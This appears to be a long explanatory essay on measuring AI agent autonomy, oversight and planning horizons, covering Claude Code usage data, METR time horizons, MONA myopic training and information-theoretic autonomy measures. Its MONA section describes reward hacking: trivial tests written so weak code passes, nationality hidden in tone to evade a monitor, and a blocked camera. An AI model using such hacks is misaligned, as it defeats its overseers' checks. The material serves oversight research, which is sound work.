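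For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled or people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

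Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. It concludes that better models can't be the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably contributed. The smooth rise is some evidence for this, but users switching gradually to each new model would also smooth out a jump. Later data from other Claude Code users look less smooth. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch found that the 99.9th percentile for one new model, Opus 4.7, spiked above 150 minutes soon after people began using it and then settled near 90.

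Anthropic also argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic contrasts the length of Claude Code's turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours, but warns that the two can't be compared directly.

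By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch this off, and experienced users do so more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the figure rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check every action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong.

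The records also fit other explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have been willing to auto-approve from the start. Interruptions per turn could also rise because the turns got longer. In the roughly 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt, the logs don't show whether the user was watching and satisfied or away from the computer.

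Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. When people interrupted, it was most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. These stops lower the agent's autonomy while they last, but the model decides when to make them, unlike the approvals that a harness requires.

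For the API, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and again for risk. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while looking up patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The group closest to the invented coding agent, deploying bug fixes to live web applications, scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. A group average can combine agents that ask before deploying with agents that don't.

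Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and treats the scores as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements. Many of the agents scored as most independent were doing fairly harmless things, which shows that high autonomy doesn't always mean high risk in practice.

Claude also judged whether a human was involved in each call. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls overall, 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. When Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. The true percentages are therefore probably lower. They could also be higher, because a customer may review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't observe. The full sample of calls also overrepresents agents that make many calls, and some of the riskiest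 actions were probably security tests.

A percentage of tool calls can also give the wrong impression of whole jobs. If an agent needs no human for 95% of its steps, and the steps are independent, it would finish only about 13% of 40-step jobs without a human (0.95^40). *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) describes the same effect in a log of purchasing work. Software could safely handle a much larger share of individual steps alone than of complete cases, because the uncertain steps accumulated.

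### Later data on who decides and who intervenes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

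This covers how much direction the agent gets, which turn lengths leave out. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. Direction and turn length are related. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Prompts from people whom the model rated as novices at the task led to about five actions, compared with 12 for experts. The study covers only interactive sessions, however. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and agents used that way are likely to be among the most autonomous.

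OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This measure resembles TCR@0, the share of tasks completed with no approvals, but Kolluri and colleagues use a fixed set of tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so better choices of task could explain part of the rise. Even with identical tasks, the figure would depend on both what the agents could do and how often people felt the need to intervene.

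Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned levels of automation. None of the work reached the top level, full autonomy. The 26% describes how Anthropic divides its work between people and AI, so it could rise even if people reviewed Claude's work as often as before.

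### Counting the steps between reviews

Turn length comes closest to measuring how long an agent works without review, but the two can differ. Anthropic's definition doesn't list an approval prompt among the events that end a turn, so one ten-minute turn could contain a dozen approvals. A turn also ends when the agent finishes, whether or not anyone looks at the result. The unreviewed run avoids both problems because only a review ends it.

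Suppose the invented coding agent takes 40 steps and the developer reviews its work after steps 5, 12 and 40. Its unreviewed runs are 5, 7 and 28 steps long, with a mean of 13.3 and a maximum of 28. For a fixed number of steps, the mean depends only on the number of reviews, so reviews after steps 13, 26 and 40 would give the same mean but a maximum of 14.

The spacing of reviews affects how much work an agent builds on a mistake. If a mistake is equally likely at every step and the next review always catches it, the agent goes an average of 10.2 steps past the mistake when the reviews come after steps 5, 12 and 40, and 6.2 steps when they are evenly spaced. The maximum number of steps between reviews is therefore more informative than the mean, and a list of all the intervals is more informative than either.

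A useful record would list the consequential actions in each unreviewed run as well as the run's length. If step 40 is the deployment, a review after step 40 comes too late to prevent it. The compromise version of the agent, which asks only before it deploys, has an unreviewed run just one step shorter than the free-running version's, but the developer can stop the one step that affects customers. If nobody reviews the finished work, the record should also mark the last run as still open.

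Run lengths can misstate how much supervision an agent gets. A developer who watches the free-running version closely could have interrupted at step 3, but the count still shows one run of 40 steps. A developer who approves everything without reading it produces short runs with almost no supervision. Logging interruptions helps a little with the first problem, but it misses supervision that didn't lead to an interruption.

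### Speed, subagents and step size

Measuring a run in minutes makes a faster agent look less autonomous. If each step takes 30 seconds, a run of 28 steps lasts 14 minutes. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one model that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If the whole run sped up by that much, it would last under six minutes, but the developer would still see the work only after 28 steps.

Waiting inflates measures of how long an agent works on its own. jellyfishresearch found a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes per turn, but this included time when the agent was idle. In a small sample, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes. Counting only the minutes in which the agent was active would remove much of this idle time. The median of one minute is also less precise than it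 seems, because the formula adds a minute to every turn and can't produce a lower figure.

Many agents now split their work among subagents, which are helper agents that run in parallel. If four subagents each take 10 steps before the developer looks at anything, the longest run by a single agent is 10 steps and the job takes about as long as 10 steps, but the developer has 40 steps to review. The number of steps to review can get far larger. Anthropic has removed a limit of 200 subagents per Claude Code session, although it still limits how many can run at once.

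Adding up the running time of parallel agents can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, spread over many agents rather than one agent working alone for three days, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that how far people let a single agent go is a separate question from how many agents they run. A log can keep the two separate by recording the longest run of any one agent and the total number of steps all the agents took between reviews.

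Counting steps avoids the problem of speed, but steps vary in size. An agent can edit 20 files with 20 tool calls, or write a short script that changes all of them in one call. If a company required a review every 10 steps, an agent that used scripts could do much more between reviews. Counts are therefore most reliable for comparing agents with the same tools and harness. Counting changed files, sent messages and deployments separately would make other comparisons fairer.

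The harness can also lengthen a run without anyone deciding to trust the agent more. In November, Anthropic (2026) added a Claude Code setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for the user's permission, then lets the turn continue. An agent can do less with this setting, because it loses every action a person might have approved, but its unreviewed runs get longer because it no longer stops to ask.

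## Measuring and limiting how far ahead an agent plans

A count of unreviewed steps doesn't show an agent's planning horizon, which is how far into the future the consequences that influence its choices lie. Suppose the invented coding agent simplifies a test at step 5 because the simpler test will let weak code pass at step 30. A developer who reviews every edit could easily approve that one because, on its own, it looks like tidying. An agent that only reacts to the latest error message wouldn't have this reason to change the test. It is therefore useful to know the planning horizon, because frequent review works best on agents whose plans don't extend from one review to the next.

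Writers on AI also use "horizon" to mean how long a task would take a person, which METR's time horizon measures, or how long an agent keeps running, which turn length in Claude Code roughly measures. An agent can have a long horizon in one sense and a short one in another.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the agent would have a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It estimates the human time for tasks that lack reliable measurements. The agent then attempts each task six times.

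METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's results. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b log t)), with a and b chosen to match the agent's record. The time horizon is the t at which this chance is 50%, which is where log t = a/b. The agent's chance of completing a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

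METR states that the time horizon does not measure how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour time horizon might work for only an hour. The time horizon also does not measure how far ahead an agent plans. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent needs a good memory for this, but it could do it without planning past the next fix.

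*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a new set of tasks because the models had outgrown the old one. The old set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on the old set, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times in the new set are still mostly estimates.

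The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the treatment of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly each time human time is multiplied by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

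Results also depend on the kind of task. In its update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Discounting and cutoffs

Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by rewarding its actions, has a standard way to set a planning horizon. The developer picks a discount factor g between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by g. The agent learns to maximise

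r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The weights 1 + g + g² + … add up to 1/(1 − g), which gives the effective horizon: 10 steps at g = 0.9 and 100 steps at g = 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth as much as that many undiscounted steps.

An agent can still act on rewards beyond its effective horizon. At g = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, but later steps still carry about 35% of the total weight (0.9^10). For any g above zero, a large enough reward also makes up for any delay. At g = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives in fifty steps is worth 1,000 × 0.9^50, or about 5.2, so the agent would choose it over an immediate reward of 1. Lowering g to 0.8 halves the effective horizon to 5 steps and cuts the value of that distant reward to 0.014, but a reward of about 70,000 at the same delay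 would still be worth about 1.

A hard cutoff limits how far ahead an agent plans. If the agent's objective counts only the next 10 steps, a reward 50 steps away has no value, however large. But the window moves forward with each step, so after 40 steps the reward comes into range and the agent will pursue it if it can. The cutoff only removes the agent's reason to prepare for the reward during the first 40 steps.

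Either method reduces the weight of distant harms along with distant rewards. In the invented payment service, an agent might introduce a rounding error at step 3 that first costs a customer money at step 50. With a cutoff of 10 steps, the agent's objective doesn't include that loss when it makes the edit. A short-sighted agent is less likely to scheme, but it also has less reason to be careful unless someone else considers the long-term effects.

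Measuring the planning horizon of a finished agent is harder than setting one in training, because the discount factor g is part of the training procedure and can't be read from the trained model. One could instead estimate g by offering the agent choices between rewards now and rewards later. An agent that passes up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 1,000 in fifty steps behaves as if g were above 0.87, since 0.87^50 is roughly one thousandth. This inference assumes that the agent discounts at a constant rate, believes the offer, and treats the test like its ordinary work, but an agent built on a language model may do none of these things.

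### Training for the next step only

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes a training method that sets g to 0, for an effective horizon of one step. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In a multi-step hack, the agent gets the high reward only by combining at least two steps, as when the coding agent weakens a test and later exploits it.

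Ordinary RL teaches such plans because a reward at the end of a run strengthens the early actions that led to it, whether or not anyone understands why they helped. MONA breaks that connection:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. An overseer scores the step. The score is the immediate reward plus an approval reward, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the job.
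3. Training makes that step more or less likely according to this score alone.
4. The agent takes its next step, and whatever reward follows has no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

The longer view comes from the overseer's approval. An agent can learn to write thorough tests, which help only later, if the overseer recognises their value in advance. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human preferences, another AI or a hand-written rule, and can take as long as necessary to judge a step. But the approval must not depend on how the step turned out. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simplified causal model, that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval but not any later state or reward. The agent can therefore still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

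### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments. Both methods got the same rewards at each step, so the difference in results comes from how far back training carried those rewards to earlier actions.

In the environment closest to the coding agent's, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model works in two steps. It first reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, which another model scores from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. It then writes code and earns up to 1 for passing its own tests. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivial tests, for example with the same expected output every time, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Averaged over ten training runs, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality held-out tests. The MONA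 agent also tried the hack during training, but its training didn't reinforce it.

In another two-step environment, the agent rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow agrees with it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Over five training runs, the ordinary RL agent and the MONA agent both learned to avoid these penalties, which averaged below 0.002 out of 1. But the ordinary RL agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey it through tone, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters swapped only the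 nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the swap made little difference.

The remaining environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each block and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode once it sees a block go in. The hack is to block the camera's view with one block and then push in both. This earns nearly twice the reward, so it scores higher unless it takes at least 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon gradually in this environment. With good approval, a horizon of one step produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons eventually produced the hack. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long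 enough for the task and too short for the hack. They could find that range because they knew what the hack was, and a developer who doesn't know this has no obvious way to tell where the safe range ends.

A further experiment on the loan task shows how easily the protection can fail when approval depends on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision and its result became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone because the frozen model detected the signal.

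These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but the language-model tests have only two steps each, so they only compare planning one step ahead with planning two. Only the grid experiment has longer runs. The experimenters also prompted the coding model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, which they believe affected what it explored. MONA is also a disadvantage when a surprising plan is a good one. It would struggle to produce "Move 37", the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would try better monitoring first.

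### Long projects from short-sighted steps

A model rewarded only for near consequences may still plan further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes RL's incentive for multi-step hacks but can't guarantee that the agent won't attempt them. Developers usually apply RL to a model that has already learned from human text, which is full of people making long plans. If that model has picked up a lasting goal or character, it may act on it across many steps even though the RL never rewarded this. Language models already show a mild form of this, since they are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) yet write coherent paragraphs.

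A short-sighted agent can also finish a long project without planning that far ahead at any one step. Suppose the example coding agent starts by writing a 40-item plan in a file, and the overseer approves because the plan looks sensible. At each later step, the harness shows the agent the file, and the agent earns approval for doing the next item. Each reward applies only to the step just taken, but the agent still deploys to production at step 40 because the foresight is in the file and the overseer's judgement.

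In MONA, a step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response it could react to, so a single step could contain a long script that does the whole job. Myopic training does not protect against hacks within a step. In the coding environment, the agent could still cheat on its second turn by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate.

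The planning horizon is therefore separate from autonomy, even though limiting it also leaves permissions unchanged. MONA training discourages plans that span several reviews, but an agent trained this way could still run all 40 steps without human review, because its overseer gave approval during training. An agent without that training could ask a human to review every edit and still choose each edit for its effect thirty steps later.

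### Looking for plans inside models

If training can't settle how far ahead a model plans, examining the model directly might. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model could improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" early and building the line towards it. The finished line might be the same either way. Lindsey and colleagues had already found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" active inside a model before it wrote any of the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* counts such a representation as planning only if it appears early and also influences the words leading up to the rhyme.

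The second condition matters because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information the model uses. Probing trains a simple program to read information out of a model's internal activity, but it can show only that the activity is compatible with a plan. Activation patching replaces some of that activity with activity from another run. If the output changes accordingly, the model was using the information.

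*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into a forward part, in which the model represents a later goal word, and a backward part, in which that goal affects the words before it. For example, if the goal is "elephant", the model has to write "an" rather than "a". The paper reports evidence of such planning across 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to the largest systems.

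*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a planning horizon. It compresses a model's internal activity into short codes and examines how much information those codes contain about later output. In tests on artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text, the horizon depended on the task, and predictions drew mostly on recent computation. The models also kept information about correct continuations they didn't use. A model therefore seems unlikely to have a single planning horizon comparable to a value of g.

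These methods can detect preparation for particular words, usually within a short passage. A single agent step can run to hundreds of words, so researchers can't convert a horizon in tokens into one in steps, let alone into days of effects on a payment service. Preparing to write "rabbit" also differs from choosing an action for its consequences. Failing to find a plan is weak evidence that none exists, since the researcher has to know roughly what to look for. The nationality swap in the loan experiment has the same limitation, although it needs no access to the model's internals.

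Even a perfect reading of a model's internal activity would miss plans that the agent keeps outside the model. While the coding agent works on item 3 of its file, it may have no internal representation of the deployment at item 40, and the developer would learn more by reading the file.

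## Measuring an agent's freedom to choose tools and subgoals

The coding agent has more autonomy if it wrote the 40-item plan in that file than if the developer did, even if its permissions and reviews are identical in both cases, because autonomy covers acting without human direction as well as without review. An agent following the developer's plan only carries out the developer's decisions, while an agent asked only for a working test chooses the subgoals itself.

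Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that philosophers sometimes connect autonomy with the range of actions open to an agent, or its "degrees of freedom". Cihon and colleagues' orchestration mark distinguishes between fixed and flexible orders of interactions, but it has only three grades, whereas information theory offers a continuous scale.

### Conditional entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy of an agent's actions is the uncertainty left for someone who already knows its instructions and observations:

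H(A | I, O) = −Σ p(i, o) Σ p(a | i, o) log₂ p(a | i, o)

Here p(i, o) is how often a combination of instructions i and observations o occurs, and p(a | i, o) is the probability that the agent then takes action a. Suppose the invented coding agent has eight tools. If a fixed workflow dictates the tool for each step, that tool has a probability of 1, so the score is 0 bits. If the agent is equally likely to pick any of the eight, the score is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it picks one tool 90% of the time and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining seven, the score is about 0.75 bits.

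To estimate these probabilities, an analyst has to observe the agent in the same situation many times. Ordinary logs are of little use because long histories of work almost never repeat. With only one action recorded for each situation, the analyst would calculate 0 bits for any agent. A harness could instead replay the same history to the model a hundred times and record which tool the model picks next.

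The score also depends on what counts as a different action. A coding agent can do almost everything through a command line, and if it uses only that tool, it scores 0 bits for tool choice even if every command is different. Subgoals are even harder to count, because "run the tests" and "check the fix" may or may not be the same subgoal.

But the main flaw is that conditional entropy measures unpredictability. An agent that picks its tools by rolling an eight-sided die scores the maximum of 3 bits, though it isn't deciding anything in a useful sense. A skilled agent that always finds the one right tool scores 0, the same as the workflow, even though nobody told it which tool to use.

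### How far an agent's own past determines its next step

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure in *Autonomy* (2008) that doesn't reward randomness. It is the amount that an agent's current state reveals about its next state, beyond what the environment already reveals. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, write it as

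Aₘ = MI(Sₙ₊₁ : Sₙ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

where Sₙ is the agent's state at step n, Eₙ is the environment's state, and m is how many earlier states of the environment the analyst includes. MI stands for mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another. Aₘ is therefore the uncertainty about the agent's next state given the environment alone, minus the uncertainty given both the environment and the agent's current state. For the agent that rolls a die, both are 3 bits, so Aₘ is 0. An agent that follows a plan in its memory scores above 0 as long as the environment doesn't give the plan away.

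This works well when the agent can't influence its environment. A coding agent can, and its edits to a repository would make much of its state predictable from the repository, which would lower the score. For an agent with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues drop the environment from the formula and use A* = MI(Sₙ₊₁ : Sₙ). When agent and environment influence each other, as a coding agent and its repository do, the correlations don't show which of them caused what. A causal version of the measure can show this if the analyst knows how the two interact, but it still can't determine how much each contributed to an effect that they produce only in combination.

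Both formulas require records of the agent's internal states. Ingel and colleagues recorded them for a small reinforcement-learning agent that had to reproduce a repeating three-symbol pattern that the environment sometimes hid. They sorted the values in the agent's memory into 15 bins and estimated the probabilities from 600 steps at a time. When the pattern was hidden more than half the time, A₀ made up most of the information that determined the agent's next state, because the agent had to rely on memory. The full state of a language-model agent includes its whole conversation so far, which is far too varied to sort into 15 bins.

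"Autonomy" in these experiments means independence from the environment, not from people. A coding agent that ignored its test results and stuck to its plan could score higher than one that read them. The score can also depend more on the task than on the agent. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared 97 simple simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path. Aₘ was close to 0 when the turn signals had fixed meanings and about 1 bit when the agents had to work out and remember which signal meant left. It barely varied within each version of the task, although the agents' internal networks differed considerably.

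Seth's *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) uses errors in prediction instead of entropy. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the formula. The analyst fits two linear models that predict a variable X, such as the number of lines the agent changes at each step. One model uses only the past of external variables Z, such as the developer's messages, and leaves an error ε. The other also uses the past of X and leaves an error ε′. Then

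G-autonomy = ln(var(ε) / var(ε′))

If adding X's own past cuts the variance of the error from 4 to 1, G-autonomy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it doesn't help, as with an agent that rolls a die, G-autonomy is 0. For normally distributed data, G-autonomy is twice a conditional mutual information like Aₘ, measured in nats. It needs numerical time series with stable statistical properties, so it is poorly suited to a record of tool names. Seth tested it on a simulation of predation, in which evolution increased autonomy.

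A fixed workflow is a problem for both approaches. *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems* (Bown and Martin, 2012) gives the example of a tape player, which is highly self-determined by these measures because its output depends on its own past and hardly at all on a musician playing along. The paper considers two remedies, excluding completely predictable systems or tracking different variables, such as which tape is in the machine and who pressed play. For the coding agent, tracking different variables means deciding whether the workflow belongs to the agent or to the developer. A workflow that cycles through eight tools in a set order has an A* of 3 bits if the order counts as part of the agent's state. If the analyst uses Aₘ and counts the order and the current position in it as part of the environment, the score is 0.

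The plan file causes a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues point out that a variable stops looking autonomous if the external variables include an exact copy of it. If the coding agent copies its plan into a file and the analyst treats the file as part of the environment, the agent's score can fall to 0 even though the agent wrote the plan.

The measurement also depends on the timescale. In Bown and Martin's example of a driverless car, you can't predict the car's speed from what the passenger is doing from second to second, but you can predict where the car will be every half hour from the destinations the passenger enters. Similarly, a developer's request may help little in predicting which tool the coding agent uses at step 12 but help a lot in predicting what the agent will have done by the end of the day.

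### Goal-directedness

An agent that chooses its own steps well should at least choose them for a purpose. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/k))]

The policy π gives the agent's actual probability of taking each action in each situation, and E is the average over what the agent does. The sum covers the agent's decisions D, each with k options, and Pa is the information available at that decision. The comparison policy π′ represents an agent that pursues the goal with some level of skill. For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, and the maximum selects the one that best predicts the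 real agent. Subtracting log(1/k) removes the accuracy of a uniform guess.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. If it moves at random, its MEG is 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69 nats, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

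MEG therefore solves the problem of the die, but an agent can't score near the maximum on both MEG and conditional entropy. No comparison policy can predict an agent better than the agent's own probabilities do, so with eight tools the two scores add up to at most 3 bits per decision. MEG is also lower when the goal is easy. If six of the eight tools would work, an agent that always picks one of those six at random scores only log₂(8/6), or about 0.42 bits.

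The measure also applies to subgoals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For example, if the coding agent can affect customers only through the deployed code, it will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the code as towards the customers. MEG doesn't show whether the agent values the code for its own sake or as a subgoal, or whether the agent or the developer chose that subgoal, so a fixed workflow that always fixes the test gets the same score as an agent that worked out the same steps on its own.

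Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the agent's environment, which for the coding agent would mean using a resettable copy of the payment service. MacDermott and colleagues tried it only on a 4-by-10 grid and warn that larger problems may be intractable. They also say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little, because any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions.

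Researchers have since tested language-model agents with a different measure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with capability. They divide the agent's improvement over random behaviour by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its capabilities:

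GD = (R(agent) − R(random)) / (R(full use) − R(random))

R is the average reward. In one task the model had to measure blocks with a noisy instrument and build the tallest possible two-block tower. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. They ran eight models, all now superseded, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored so close to 1 on the measuring tasks that it is unclear whether they fell short.

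This measure separates effort from capability, but only for a goal that someone else set. A coding agent could score 1 while asking for approval at every step. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot establish how an agent pursues a goal. It found that a language model moving through a grid had a rough internal map of its own position and the goal's, and that its actions were broadly consistent with the map.

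### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define an agent's empowerment as the most information it could send to its own sensors through its actions:

Empowerment = max MI(Aⁿ : Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses after them, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing the sequence. This is the information-theoretic capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later observations. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment. On an open grid, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent can reach. The agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits, and a box that it can see and push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits.

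Because empowerment is a maximum, it doesn't depend on what the agent actually chooses. Klyubin and colleagues describe it as "how much the agent could do in principle". Two agents with the same tools in the same environment have the same empowerment, even if one follows a script and the other improvises. Removing a tool can lower empowerment but never raise it. So empowerment is closer to a measure of permission than of autonomy. The same is true of attainable utility, a related measure of how well an agent could pursue various goals.

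A review affects empowerment only if the developer might refuse. Suppose the coding agent can either deploy or not deploy, and sees the result. It has 1 bit of empowerment, and keeps that 1 bit if the developer reviews every request but always approves. If the developer refuses half the requests at random, empowerment falls to about 0.32 bits. Requiring approval therefore has the same effect on empowerment as making the permission less reliable.

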